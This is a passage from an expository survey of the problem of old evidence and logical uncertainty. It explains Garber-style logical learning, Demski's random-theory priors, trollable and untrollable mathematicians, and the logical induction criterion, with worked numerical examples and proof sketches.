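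Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, shift attention from the new theory to its competitors. They propose that a hypothesis H gains confirmation as we become more confident that only H can account for the known evidence E. If E is certain, something must account for it, and only H could, then H is true. Credence in H can therefore never be lower than the credence that H is the only possible account, so if the latter rises above the current credence in H, credence in H must rise too. This fits part of the Mercury story well, since astronomers had spent decades looking for other explanations. A scientist could also gain this confidence without learning any implication of H, for example by discovering that a rival fails.

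Howson eventually rejected Garber's whole approach in *Putting on the Garber style?* (2017), arguing that Garber's solution and its successors, including Hartmann and Fitelson's, have serious internal difficulties and that no solution of this type can succeed. He also thinks that Garber's departure from classical probability was unnecessary, because there is a straightforward classical solution, which Rosenkrantz had pointed to earlier. According to *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, a blog post whose author wrote to him to check, Howson concluded in the same article that subjective Bayesianism, the position he had defended, cannot solve the problem and, as a foundation for a logic of confirmation, "must be accounted a failure".

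These claims are compatible if the probabilities in the classical solution are not anyone's present credences. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives three heads in a row a probability of 1/8, even after someone has watched the tosses. If P(E|H) is likewise a fact about H, knowing E doesn't raise it to 1, and old evidence can support a theory just as new evidence can. This is an attractive answer to the static question, but it leaves open what probability E has if H is false, because "some other theory is true" isn't a specific theory and doesn't fix a probability for E. It helps less with the dynamic question. On the classical view, general relativity gave Mercury's advance the same probability before and after Einstein's calculation, so his confidence must have changed because he learned what that probability was, which is again logical learning.

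### Three coherent scientists

Suppose three scientists are certain of E, and each has credence 0.4 in H and 0.4 that H implies E. They differ only in their credence that H is true and implies E. Then somebody proves that H implies E.

| | Credence in "H and (H ⊢ E)" | Credence in H after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| First scientist | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Second scientist | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Third scientist | 0.02 | 0.05 |

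The top row is Garber's example. He observed in a footnote that his method also produces assignments like those in the other rows, where the discovery leaves the probability of H unchanged or lowers it. All three scientists are coherent, respect modus ponens, and conditionalize correctly.

A rule against the bottom row would not work, because the scientist in that row is sometimes the sensible one. Jeffrey imagined a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the true value of the gravitational redshift, the slight reddening of light as it moves away from a massive body. Nobody would trust the theory more for this. People would suspect that it was inconsistent and so implied everything, including the redshift. Eells thought that only the details of particular cases could separate good reactions from bad ones. He endorsed a description of prior credences as a kind of summary of a person's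 mixed evidence, hunches and half-remembered facts.

That may be right about an individual physicist, but it leaves much of the learning unexplained. Before November 1915, Einstein would have needed a view on how much it should help his theory if the equations gave 43 arcseconds a century, and similar views about every other consequence he might one day derive. If those views had been bad, nothing in Garber's construction would have corrected them. In L*, each new implication is a separate symbol, and earlier implications bear on it only if the reasoner's initial credences already connect them. Garber and his successors established that learning a logical fact can raise a coherent reasoner's credence in a theory. But they assumed the conditional credences that make it rise in the right cases, without explaining how a reasoner could come to have them.

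## Updating on theorems as they are proved (2012 to 2018)

In the 2010s a small group of researchers tried to supply the prior credences that Garber had taken for granted. They looked for a definite rule that gives every sentence of a mathematical language an initial credence, so that a reasoner could then conditionalize on each theorem as it is proved. Many of them worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced logical induction. They published much of this work on research forums, often as sketches.

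### A theory drawn at random

In 2012 Abram Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed a prior, meaning a full set of initial credences, built from random theories:

1. Fix a simple way of generating sentences at random, so that every sentence has some chance of coming up and short ones come up more often.
2. Draw sentences one after another. Discard any that contradicts the sentences kept so far.
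3. Continue forever. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it appears somewhere in the resulting list.

These credences are coherent. A theorem cannot contradict a consistent list, so it eventually appears on the list and has credence 1. If A implies B, then once A is on the list, nothing that contradicts B can be added, and B eventually appears too.

Nobody can run this procedure exactly, because no general method can tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation draws many lists, searches each for contradictions for a limited time, and counts how often A appears before its negation. The time limit gradually increases. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected ones become rarer and the measured frequency approaches the true value. Until the search runs long enough, the approximation treats a theorem with a very long proof like an open conjecture,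 with a credence that depends on how well it fits everything else. This looks like a reasonable picture of logical uncertainty.

Demski pointed out a limitation of his prior. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A reasoner who uses Demski's prior and verifies the conjecture for more and more even numbers will not in general approach certainty that it is true.

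### What no computable method can learn

A year later Demski and Will Sawin found that filling this gap has a drawback. Their result concerns two kinds of mathematical claim. A Π1 claim, such as Goldbach's conjecture, is that every number has a certain property, which one can check by calculation. A Π2 claim has the more complicated form "for every number there is another". The twin prime conjecture is Π2 because it holds that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes.

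According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a reasoner must end up with arbitrarily low credences in some short, true Π2 claims if its credences come from a computable process of approximation, satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, and approach 1 for every true Π1 claim as examples accumulate. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe the conflict, no method can be computable, learn every true generalisation from its instances, satisfy even a very weak form of coherence in the limit, and also avoid extreme credences in claims that nobody has proved or refuted.

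The reason is easiest to see for a reasoner who is fully coherent in the limit. If a Π2 claim is false, it fails at some particular number. For example, if the twin prime conjecture is false, then for some number N there are no twin primes above N. That is a true Π1 claim, so the reasoner becomes certain of it, and her credence in the twin prime conjecture goes to 0. Suppose she also keeps some credence above 0 in every true Π2 claim. Then a Π2 claim is true exactly when her estimates eventually stay above some positive level. This would give a mechanical recipe for turning every "for every number there is another" claim into an equivalent "there is a number such that for every other" claim. A standard theorem of computability theory rules out any such recipe, so her credence in some true Π2 claim must go to 0.

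The conflict also arises outside Demski's construction. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) starts from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any inductive logic: its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. The paper examines a 1982 framework in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker framework based on what is provable, whose probabilities are definable but still not computable.

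### The two-update problem

A reasoner who approximates Demski's prior changes her credences both by conditionalizing on evidence and by searching longer for contradictions to improve her approximation. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*, a post about work by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, reports that every prior they considered had this second kind of change, and that it never looked like a Bayesian update.

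A small example shows the difference. Suppose the random process can draw only p, q and their negations, each with probability 1/4. The credence in p is then 1/2. Now suppose the reasoner learns "p or q".

- If she conditionalizes, she discards the case in which both are false. Three equally likely cases remain, and p is true in two of them, so her credence in p becomes 2/3.
- If she adds "p or q" to her axioms and runs the process again, the first draw may be p, which makes p true, or not-p, which makes it false. It may also be not-q, which now forces p to be true, or q, which leaves p at 1/2. The average is 5/8.

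Demski's approximation responds to a newly found proof in the second way, because it rejects contradictory draws as they come up. A puzzle due to Paul Christiano, who also worked on logical uncertainty, suggests that it matters whether an agent treats finding a proof like making an observation. Two agents want to know whether every number has some checkable property. They have the same prior, but one has far more computing power. Both have a machine that checks the property for any number, quickly for small numbers and slowly for large ones. The powerful agent has already proved that the small numbers have the property, so the machine's results for them are old evidence to her, like the astronomical observations in the original problem. They cannot change her credences, and she has to wait for the results for large numbers. The weaker agent can learn from the small numbers immediately. Unless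 the powerful agent's own proofs raised her credence in the generalisation by as much as the machine's results raise the weaker agent's, her extra computing power has put her at a disadvantage.

### Conditionalizing on logic itself

An obvious remedy is to turn the second change into the first, by having the reasoner start with credences that ignore logic and conditionalize on each logical fact as she proves it. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* applies this to the simplest case, in which every sentence starts with credence 1/2, independently of all the others. When the reasoner learns that X implies Y, she discards the cases where X is true and Y is false. If Y is new to her, this halves the odds on X, because it removes half the cases where X is true and none where X is false. If she learns that some new sentence Z implies X, the odds on X double.

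| What she learns, in order | Odds on X | Credence in X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| X implies Y₁ | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |
| X implies Y₂ | 1 to 4 | 0.2 |
| X implies Y₃ | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
| Six new sentences each imply X | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |

There are always more implications of this sort, because X implies "X or Y" for every Y, and "X and Y" implies X. Whoever chooses the order of the proofs can therefore use trivial truths to move the reasoner's credence in X wherever they like. The credence can settle only at 0 or 1, and if the axioms leave X undecided, the order of proofs may determine which.

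The implications have this effect because she hasn't learned whether the statements X implies are true. Suppose that after learning that X implies Y₁, she also learns that Y₁ is true. She then discards the remaining cases where Y₁ is false. X is also false in all of them, so the odds on X return to 1 to 1. If she had learned Y₁ first, learning the implication wouldn't have changed her odds on X.

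Independent credences of 1/2 are a crude prior, and the natural candidate for a better one is Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses, weighted by simplicity, and updates by Bayes' rule. But the mixture gives probability 0 to the event that all the predicted truth values are logically consistent, so conditionalizing on logic would mean dividing by zero. Adding hypothetical machines that can decide logical implication removes this obstacle, but then no algorithm can approximate the result. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 3* considers machines that may revise each answer a limited number of times, and leaves open whether the result of updating on logic could then be approximated.

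### How to manipulate a mathematician

By May 2016 Demski had proved that the problem affects far more than the crude prior. The title of his post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* refers to internet trolls, who provoke others for fun. The troll in the post shows a mathematician only genuine theorems, but chooses which ones and in what order.

The simplest version of the proof is due mainly to Garrabrant. It assumes that the mathematician's credences are computable, respect the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not", and give no theorem a credence of 0. It also assumes that she conditionalizes on each theorem she sees. Take any sentence x in which her credence is strictly between 0 and 1.

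The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can answer yes or no for every sentence while always answering yes for provable sentences and no for refutable ones. If there were such an algorithm, one could write a program that runs it on the sentence "this program outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Because the program stops, ordinary arithmetic can prove the sentence if the output is 1 and refute it if the output is 0, so the algorithm's answer is wrong in both cases.

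1. Consider the mathematician's credence in a sentence t, on the supposition that x is true. If this were above 1/2 for every theorem and at most 1/2 for every refutable sentence, it would give exactly the algorithm that cannot exist.
2. So there is a mistake somewhere. Either some theorem t has P(t|x) of at most 1/2, or some refutable sentence has a conditional credence above 1/2, in which case its negation is a theorem with a conditional credence below 1/2. Either way, there is a theorem t with P(t|x) ≤ 1/2.
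3. Since t is a theorem, "x implies t" is a theorem too. The troll proves this implication to the mathematician and keeps quiet about t.
4. When she conditionalizes on it, she keeps every case in which x is false. Of the cases in which x is true, she keeps only those in which t is true, which carry at most half of their probability. The odds on x fall by at least half.
5. Her new credences still satisfy the assumptions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the trick, as long as her credence in x is above 0.

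To push x up, the troll applies the same steps to its negation. In Demski's own version, the mathematician conditionalizes on the statement that a theorem is provable, much as Garber's reasoner conditionalizes on "H implies E". Demski proved that, for some sentences that the axioms never decide, the troll can still move her credence back and forth forever, bringing it arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

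Demski compares step 4 to learning that the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox. The paradox is that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. The troll arranges for every such surprise to shift confidence in the same direction.

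The troll can mislead the mathematician about sentences she will eventually prove, until she proves them, as well as about sentences that no proof will ever decide, where her beliefs might not matter much. Demski worried less about malicious people than about mathematicians "trolling themselves" by an unlucky choice of what to prove next. One reader suggested that a proof search might balance each implication from x with one from its negation, which would at least confine the swings. That could help in practice, but the mathematician would then depend on the search to protect her.

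Another suggestion, which Demski heard at MIRI, was that the mathematician ignores the source of her information. If someone shows you only red balls from a pit, your conclusions depend on whether you think he picks them at random. Similarly, a mathematician who expected the troll to show her evidence against x could discount it. Demski's follow-up *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* sketches a reason to doubt this. The manipulation seems fairly easy because each theorem need not halve the odds, so a troll with modest computing power may succeed.

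Demski insisted on conditionalization because he wanted a kind of consistency over time. If a reasoner decides today how she should respond to a possible proof, it seems that she should respond that way when the proof arrives. He admitted that he hadn't fully worked out this argument, and in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he called the model of rationality he had built on it "highly questionable".

### The untrollable mathematician

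Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian solution, which Demski wrote up in January 2018 as *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat kept Demski's random list of sentences but used a simpler consistency check that relies only on truth tables and always finishes. He also treated the list as the order in which theorems arrive. The mathematician reasons as if nature drew sentences from a fixed distribution μ and announced each one unless it contradicted earlier announcements. When the fifth theorem arrives, she conditionalizes on "the fifth sentence announced is this one", whereas the earlier mathematician would have conditionalized only on the theorem being true.

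As long as the announcements leave a sentence S open, the probability that S is drawn next is at least μ(S), so her credence in S cannot fall below μ(S). For the same reason, it cannot rise above 1 − μ(not-S). If μ assigns probability 0.01 to both S and not-S, her credence in S stays between 0.01 and 0.99, no matter what the troll has shown her.

An example shows how the troll loses his influence. Suppose X and not-X each have probability 0.1 in μ, Y and not-Y each have probability 0.05, and no other sentence bears on them. The mathematician has just heard that X implies Y. The next relevant draw is X or not-X with probability 1/3 each, or Y or not-Y with probability 1/6 each. Drawing not-Y now rules out X, while drawing Y leaves X and not-X equally likely. Her credence in X is therefore 1/3 + 1/12, or about 0.42, whereas in the earlier scheme it fell to 0.33. If Y and not-Y had probability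 0.001 each, it would fall only to about 0.498. Because the probabilities in μ add up to 1, the troll soon has to use sentences that are very unlikely to be drawn before X or not-X, and these barely change her credence.

Her credences also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. The limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order. If the announcements include every logical truth, the limit is coherent. Eisenstat recovered these properties, which the troll had destroyed, without giving up conditionalization.

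The solution has drawbacks, which readers of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result, discussed in the comments. At most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more in μ, so the guarantee that a sentence's probability stays between 0.01 and 0.99 covers at most 100 sentences. For any margin, however small, the limits allow the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences to come within that margin of both 0 and 1 before they settle. More importantly, the mathematician never learns what sort of sentence is coming next. Even after a troll has shown her a thousand implications that count against X, she expects the next announcement to be an ordinary draw from μ.

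She may also be poor at learning frequencies. In notes from a workshop on such priors, Jeremy Hahn asked that a reasoner who learns that 90 percent of a sequence of statements are true should have a credence of about 0.9 in any particular one, unless logic requires a different value. This requirement is close to what Savage wanted for the digits of pi. Hahn reports that Demski's 2012 prior fails it. Eisenstat's prior draws sentences in much the same way, and there is no obvious reason it would do better.

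### Noticing that a theory made a known fact unlikely

The troll can also exploit a natural rule about old evidence, which is to lower confidence in a theory H whenever a scientist works out that H gave a low probability to some E she has known for years. The rule is right if H strictly implies that E is false, because E then refutes H, but it goes wrong if H only makes E unlikely. Suppose H is the hypothesis that a coin is fair, and the old evidence is a record of a thousand tosses. H gives each particular sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1024. The troll could go through the record ten tosses at a time, point out each time how improbable the result was, and drive confidence in H towards 0, even if the record looks exactly like that of a fair coin.

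The effect on H should depend on whether its alternatives made the same results more likely than H did. For coins, this is easy to calculate. For a scientific theory, working out what H implies about E may take months, and doing the same for its rivals may take years, so a scientist often has only half of the comparison. Whoever chooses which calculations she sees can show her the half that counts against H and postpone the rest, just as the troll proves that x implies t and says nothing about t. A rule that always raises the probability of H when H turns out to have made a known fact likely can be exploited in the same way to favor H.

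So noticing that H made E unlikely should sometimes leave the scientist's confidence in H unchanged. How much the discovery should count seems to depend on how the scientist noticed it and on whether discoveries of that kind have been a good guide in the past. Eisenstat's mathematician is safe from the troll, but she cannot learn from experience how much a discovery should count, because she treats every announcement as a draw from the same fixed distribution.

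## What logical induction guarantees (2016)

Demski and Eisenstat looked for the right initial credences and then updated them by conditionalization. In logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues had published more than a year before Eisenstat's solution appeared, a reasoner posts a price for every mathematical sentence every day. The only requirement is that no efficient betting strategy can keep profiting from those prices without limit. The initial credences and the rule for changing them are left open. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from reasoning about mathematics, including the proper use of old evidence. They designed their criterion to secure two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten of the others follow.

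### Prices, proofs and worlds

Suppose a reasoner keeps a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. On day n she fills in column n with her credences. The spreadsheet contains only the credences she has written down, which separates what she already believes from what she could work out with more time. For example, anyone can see that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but with forty ones most people would have to count.

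A market is a computable sequence of such columns, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which every entry is a rational number from 0 to 1. A share in A is worth a dollar if A is true and nothing if A is false. If Pₙ(A) = 0.75, then on day n the reasoner has credence 0.75 in A and will buy or sell shares in A at 75 cents each.

The reasoner receives proved statements through a deductive process, a finite list that grows day by day. Dₙ is the list on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

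Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that if a share paid out when its sentence appeared on the list, traders would be betting on whether somebody will prove the sentence, not whether it is true. If the axioms never decide A, shares in A and in not-A would both be worthless, though one of the two sentences must be true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value shares by means of worlds.

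A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is propositionally consistent if it obeys the truth tables for "and", "or", "not" and "if". The plausible worlds on day n are the propositionally consistent ones in which everything in Dₙ is true. These are much like Garber's possible states, because the truth tables treat a sentence such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" as a single symbol. Some plausible worlds make that sentence true and "100 is the sum of two primes" false, until the deductive process lists the logical truth that connects them. As the list grows, it rules out more of the impossible worlds.

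Suppose someone buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" appears on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 in total, even if the axioms prove neither A nor B.

### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a betting strategy that buys and sells shares in sentences at the reasoner's current prices. For each day, it specifies how many shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences, as a function of the prices up to and including that day. An order to buy three shares in A at 40 cents and sell two in B at 30 cents costs a net 60 cents.

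The function must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices produces only a small change in the order. This requirement matters for sentences that refer to their own prices, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a trader profits by buying it; otherwise it is false and a trader profits by selling it. A strategy that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price the reasoner could post. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price. For a sequence of such sentences, one about each day, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices approach 50 cents.

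Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem appears on the list, it is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost everything it spent. If the theorem appears on day 100, the possible loss never exceeds $50. From then on, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world. The trader is $50 ahead on day 100 and $500 ahead on day 1,000, and its profit grows without limit.

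A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unbounded while its possible losses stay bounded. Formally, let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the net value, in world W, of everything the trader has bought and sold by day n, including cash. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, taken over every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

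A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor over that process. A trader is polynomial-time if the number of computing steps it needs to write out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor by giving an algorithm that produces one.

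### A weaker Dutch book

The reasoner in the earlier example has credence 0.1 that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, which it is. Under the classical argument, selling a single ticket on the digit at that price makes her incoherent. She can still satisfy the logical induction criterion despite that loss. She can satisfy it even if a trader with the right answer built in buys a share in the digit every day, making 90 cents on each while her price stays at 10 cents. The trader exploits her only if its total profits grow without bound, and they don't if her price rises quickly enough towards a dollar once the deductive process has revealed the digit.

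To profit from one digit after another, a trader has to keep working out what the digits are. A bookmaker with unlimited computing power could always do this, which is why the classical condition demands logical omniscience. A polynomial-time trader cannot if the digits lie far enough out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, in their shorter account of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), credit Hacking and Eells with calling for some weaker Dutch book condition. Hacking had changed which situations count as possible for the reasoner, whereas the new criterion mainly restricts the bettor. The framework does not depend on polynomial time in particular. With a narrower class of traders, the reasoner would need less computing power and would learn less.

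The criterion is also stricter than the classical condition in one way, because exploitation requires only possible gains, not guaranteed ones. Suppose that the axioms never decide A, and that the price of A falls towards 0. A trader buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. On every day some plausible world makes A true, and in that world each share is worth a dollar, so the possible gains have no limit. The price of A therefore cannot approach 0, and by a similar argument it cannot approach 1. Classical coherence allows a credence of 0 in a sentence that the axioms leave open, because a trader who buys shares in it may lose money, and a Dutch book requires a guaranteed profit.

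### Trading a sentence against its double negation

Let A be Goldbach's conjecture, and suppose that on some day the reasoner prices A at 40 cents and "not not-A" at 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys shares in the cheaper sentence and sells the same number in the more expensive one. The number of shares equals the price difference in dollars, so here the trader buys 0.2 shares of A and sells 0.2 shares of "not not-A".

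| | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for 0.2 shares in A | −8 cents | −8 cents |
| Received for 0.2 shares in "not not-A" | +12 cents | +12 cents |
| Value of the shares bought | +20 cents | 0 |
| Owed on the shares sold | −20 cents | 0 |
| Total | +4 cents | +4 cents |

The trader makes 4 cents whether or not Goldbach was right, and its instructions contain nothing about even numbers or primes. It doesn't have to wait for a proof, because the truth tables give a sentence and its double negation the same value in every plausible world from the first day. The order is also continuous, since it shrinks smoothly to zero as the gap between the prices closes.

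The trader earns d² dollars a day from a gap of d dollars between the prices of a sentence and its double negation. If the gap stayed at 20 cents, the trader would be $40 ahead after a thousand days, without ever risking a loss. In a logical inductor, the squares of the daily gaps must therefore have a finite sum, so the gap must shrink to 0. The trader could also use a new sentence every day, so the two prices must converge even when the reasoner has not priced each day's sentence before.

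### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

Suppose a computer program is very slow and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this about all inputs at once. For any particular input n, "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because running the program proves it. These sentences are quick to write down, but proving them might take 1 day for the first input, 10 for the second and 100 for the third, with the delays growing ever faster.

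A theorem called provability induction covers lists of this kind. Suppose A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are theorems, and some algorithm can write out the nth one in time polynomial in n. Then in any logical inductor, Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1. For all large enough n, the reasoner has a credence close to 1 in Aₙ by day n, even if the proof comes much later. If every sentence on such a list is refutable, Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 0.

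To prove this, suppose that the prices do not approach 1. Then for some positive number ε, say 0.1, the price Pₙ(Aₙ) is below 1 − ε on infinitely many days. Consider a trader with these instructions:

1. Wait for a day n on which Aₙ costs less than 1 − ε, and buy one share in it.
2. Buy nothing more until Aₙ has come out true in every plausible world.
3. Return to step 1.

Each Aₙ is a theorem, so every share eventually settles at a dollar, and the trader gains more than ε on it. The trader never holds more than one unsettled share, for which it paid less than a dollar, so it can never be more than a dollar down. There are infinitely many cheap days, so the trader can keep buying, and after k settled shares it has gained more than kε. With limited losses and unlimited profits, it exploits the market. But no polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the prices must approach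 1.

(The full proof replaces the sharp threshold in step 1 with a continuous one. The trader may also notice late that a share has settled, because it has limited time each day to follow the deductive process.)

The length of the wait in step 2 makes no difference to the proof. Even if each share took a thousand years to settle, the trader's profits would slowly grow past every limit. This is why the reasoner's credences can get ahead of the proofs by an ever-growing margin. Garrabrant and colleagues compare her to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received pages of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

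The theorem also covers rates faster than one sentence a day. An algorithm can efficiently write out the odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences as two separate lists. The theorem applies to each list, so the reasoner must eventually keep up with two sentences a day. The same reasoning works for any polynomial rate.

A related theorem deals with sentences that are individually uncertain. Before anyone has run the slow program on input n, the reasoner may not know whether it will output 0, 1 or 2, but as n grows, her three prices on day n must add up to about a dollar. If they added up to $1.20 again and again, a trader could sell one share in each, wait until exactly one turned out to be worth a dollar, and keep 20 cents.

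Suppose an algorithm efficiently lists pairs of hypotheses and consequences, and in every pair the hypothesis implies the consequence. By provability induction, a logical inductor's credence in these implications approaches 1, whatever its initial credences. Garber's construction had no counterpart to this guarantee, because it left any connection between one implication and the next to the scientist's initial credences. Provability induction applies only to implications in such a list, though, and it doesn't determine how much one unexpected implication should raise the credence in a theory.

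### Digits that nobody can predict

Another theorem formalizes Savage's standard that credences should match the rate at which similar claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7", which should cost about 10 cents for large n if the digits are hard to predict. But a polynomial-time trader can calculate the nth digit of pi by day n, so the example strictly needs digits much further out. They use the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. Ack(3, 3) is 61, while Ack(4, 4) has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. The resulting sentences are easy to write down, but after the first few, no one can hope to check them soon.

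For this theorem, the list is hard to predict if no efficient rule can pick out a group of sentences that is true more often, or less often, than the rest. More precisely, the list is pseudorandom with frequency p if, whenever an efficient rule selects infinitely many sentences from it, the proportion of selected sentences that are true approaches p. The rule may depend continuously on the market's prices. If the list is pseudorandom with frequency p and each sentence on it is provable or refutable, then Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches p.

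The argument again starts from the assumption that the prices fail to do this. Say that p is 0.1 and the price is below 9 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can buy small amounts on those days, never holding more than one unsettled share in total. Buying when the price is low and there is room in the budget is itself an efficient selection rule, so about a tenth of what the trader buys turns out true. In the long run, its shares cost less than 9 cents each and pay 10 cents on average, so its profits grow without limit. If the price were too high infinitely often, a trader could profit by selling in the same way.

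The figure of 10 cents assumes that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense, which is very plausible but unproven. The price of each sentence eventually moves to 0 or 1, when the deductive process reaches the digit it describes.

Like Hacking's condition, the logical induction criterion allows a reasoner to be almost certain, for no reason, that some distant digit of pi is a 9. But she can't keep making this mistake about digit after digit, because a trader would keep profiting by betting against her.

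Her record of success can still be misleading. Suppose that sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that the sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether some distant digit of pi is even. Credences of about 0.5 are right for all of them. But if a cluster of a billion turns out true, the reasoner will have given credence 0.5 to a billion true sentences in a row. The next cluster may then swing the average the other way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem that still gives 0.5 here, because it considers only selection rules that leave enough time between choices for earlier answers to come in.

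### Prices settle down and become coherent

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges no matter what order the deductive process lists its theorems in, so Demski's troll could not keep a price moving back and forth forever.

Suppose the price of A never settled, but fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high one, and earn at least 20 cents per round. The continuous version buys gradually as the price falls from 45 cents to 40 and sells gradually as it rises from 55 to 60, which still earns at least 10 cents per round. The profit comes entirely from changes in the reasoner's price, so the strategy works even if nobody ever proves or refutes A.

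The trader must limit its holdings, because exploitation requires its possible losses to stay bounded. If it bought a share every day the price was low, it might hold 10 shares in one round, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after. Every round would make a profit, but the possible losses in the middle of each round would keep growing. Garrabrant and colleagues' trader never holds more than one share.

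The limiting prices, written P∞, are also coherent in the classical sense. It is enough to show that every theorem has limit 1, that every refutable sentence has limit 0, and that when A and B provably exclude each other, the price of "A or B" approaches the sum of their prices. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the theorem appeared on the list, then buy a share every day at a certain profit of about 10 cents. A trader could sell a refutable sentence in the same way. For the third condition, suppose A settled at 30 cents, B at 40 cents and "A or B" at 60 cents. A trader could buy "A or B" and sell both A and B. Once the list rules out A and B both being true, the trader's holdings and debts cancel in every plausible world, and it keeps 10 cents a day.

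A logical inductor's credences become coherent in the limit but need not be coherent on any given day. Demski's random theories had already produced computable credences with a coherent limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider their main advance to be the theorems about how soon the credences become good.

The reasoner in "Logical Induction" is still subject to Demski and Sawin's impossibility result. She is computable, coherent in the limit and never certain without proof, so there must be true generalisations that she doesn't come to believe fully from their instances. For example, for each input n, she becomes nearly certain by day n that the slow program will output 0, 1 or 2. But her credence that this holds for every input stays below some number less than 1 in the long run, because the axioms don't prove it.

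Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the framework does not account for the structure of "every" and "some", and so reveals nothing about how "7 has this property" is related to "some number has this property". This overstates the problem, because the deductive process eventually lists the fact that the first sentence implies the second, so in the limit credence in the second must be at least as high as credence in the first. But the criterion doesn't require the limiting credence in a generalisation to match the support its instances jointly give it. They also complain that the criterion takes the axioms as given and cannot explain why anyone should trust them. This is fair, although Garrabrant and colleagues set out only to say how a reasoner should anticipate what a given set of axioms will prove.

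### Proof by contradiction, and no deadline

All these proofs follow the same plan. One supposes that the prices never come to reflect some pattern, then writes down an efficient trader that would profit from the failure. Since the market is a logical inductor, no such trader exists, so the failure cannot happen. Garrabrant and colleagues offer this as the intuitive case for the whole theory, arguing that if there is an efficient method for spotting a pattern and the prices don't learn to reflect it, then "a clever trader can use that pattern to exploit the market". The conclusion holds for every logical inductor, no matter how it calculates its prices, so the proof doesn't describe the calculation. The trader doesn't have to make any actual trades either, because it appears only in the supposition that turns out to be false.

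The guarantees are also asymptotic. If Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1, then for every margin, however small, the price eventually stays within that margin of 1, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change a logical inductor's prices in any way on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. One could set every price on day 23 to 0, or fill the first million columns of the spreadsheet with arbitrary prices. The criterion therefore never implies that a particular credence on a particular day is reasonable.

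A better theorem could not supply a general deadline, because no algorithm can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to recognise a theorem. Suppose an algorithm could take any sentence and any margin and return a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of a dollar, provided the sentence is a theorem. One could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence A is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One search looks for a proof of A. The other looks for a margin, and a day after the corresponding deadline, on which the price of A is outside the margin. If A is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If A is not a theorem, its price converges to something below a dollar, so only the second succeeds. The two searches would therefore always settle whether A is a theorem, but no algorithm can do this for every sentence of arithmetic, so the deadline algorithm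 cannot exist.

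## How the algorithm learns, and what it leaves unexplained (2016 to 2022)

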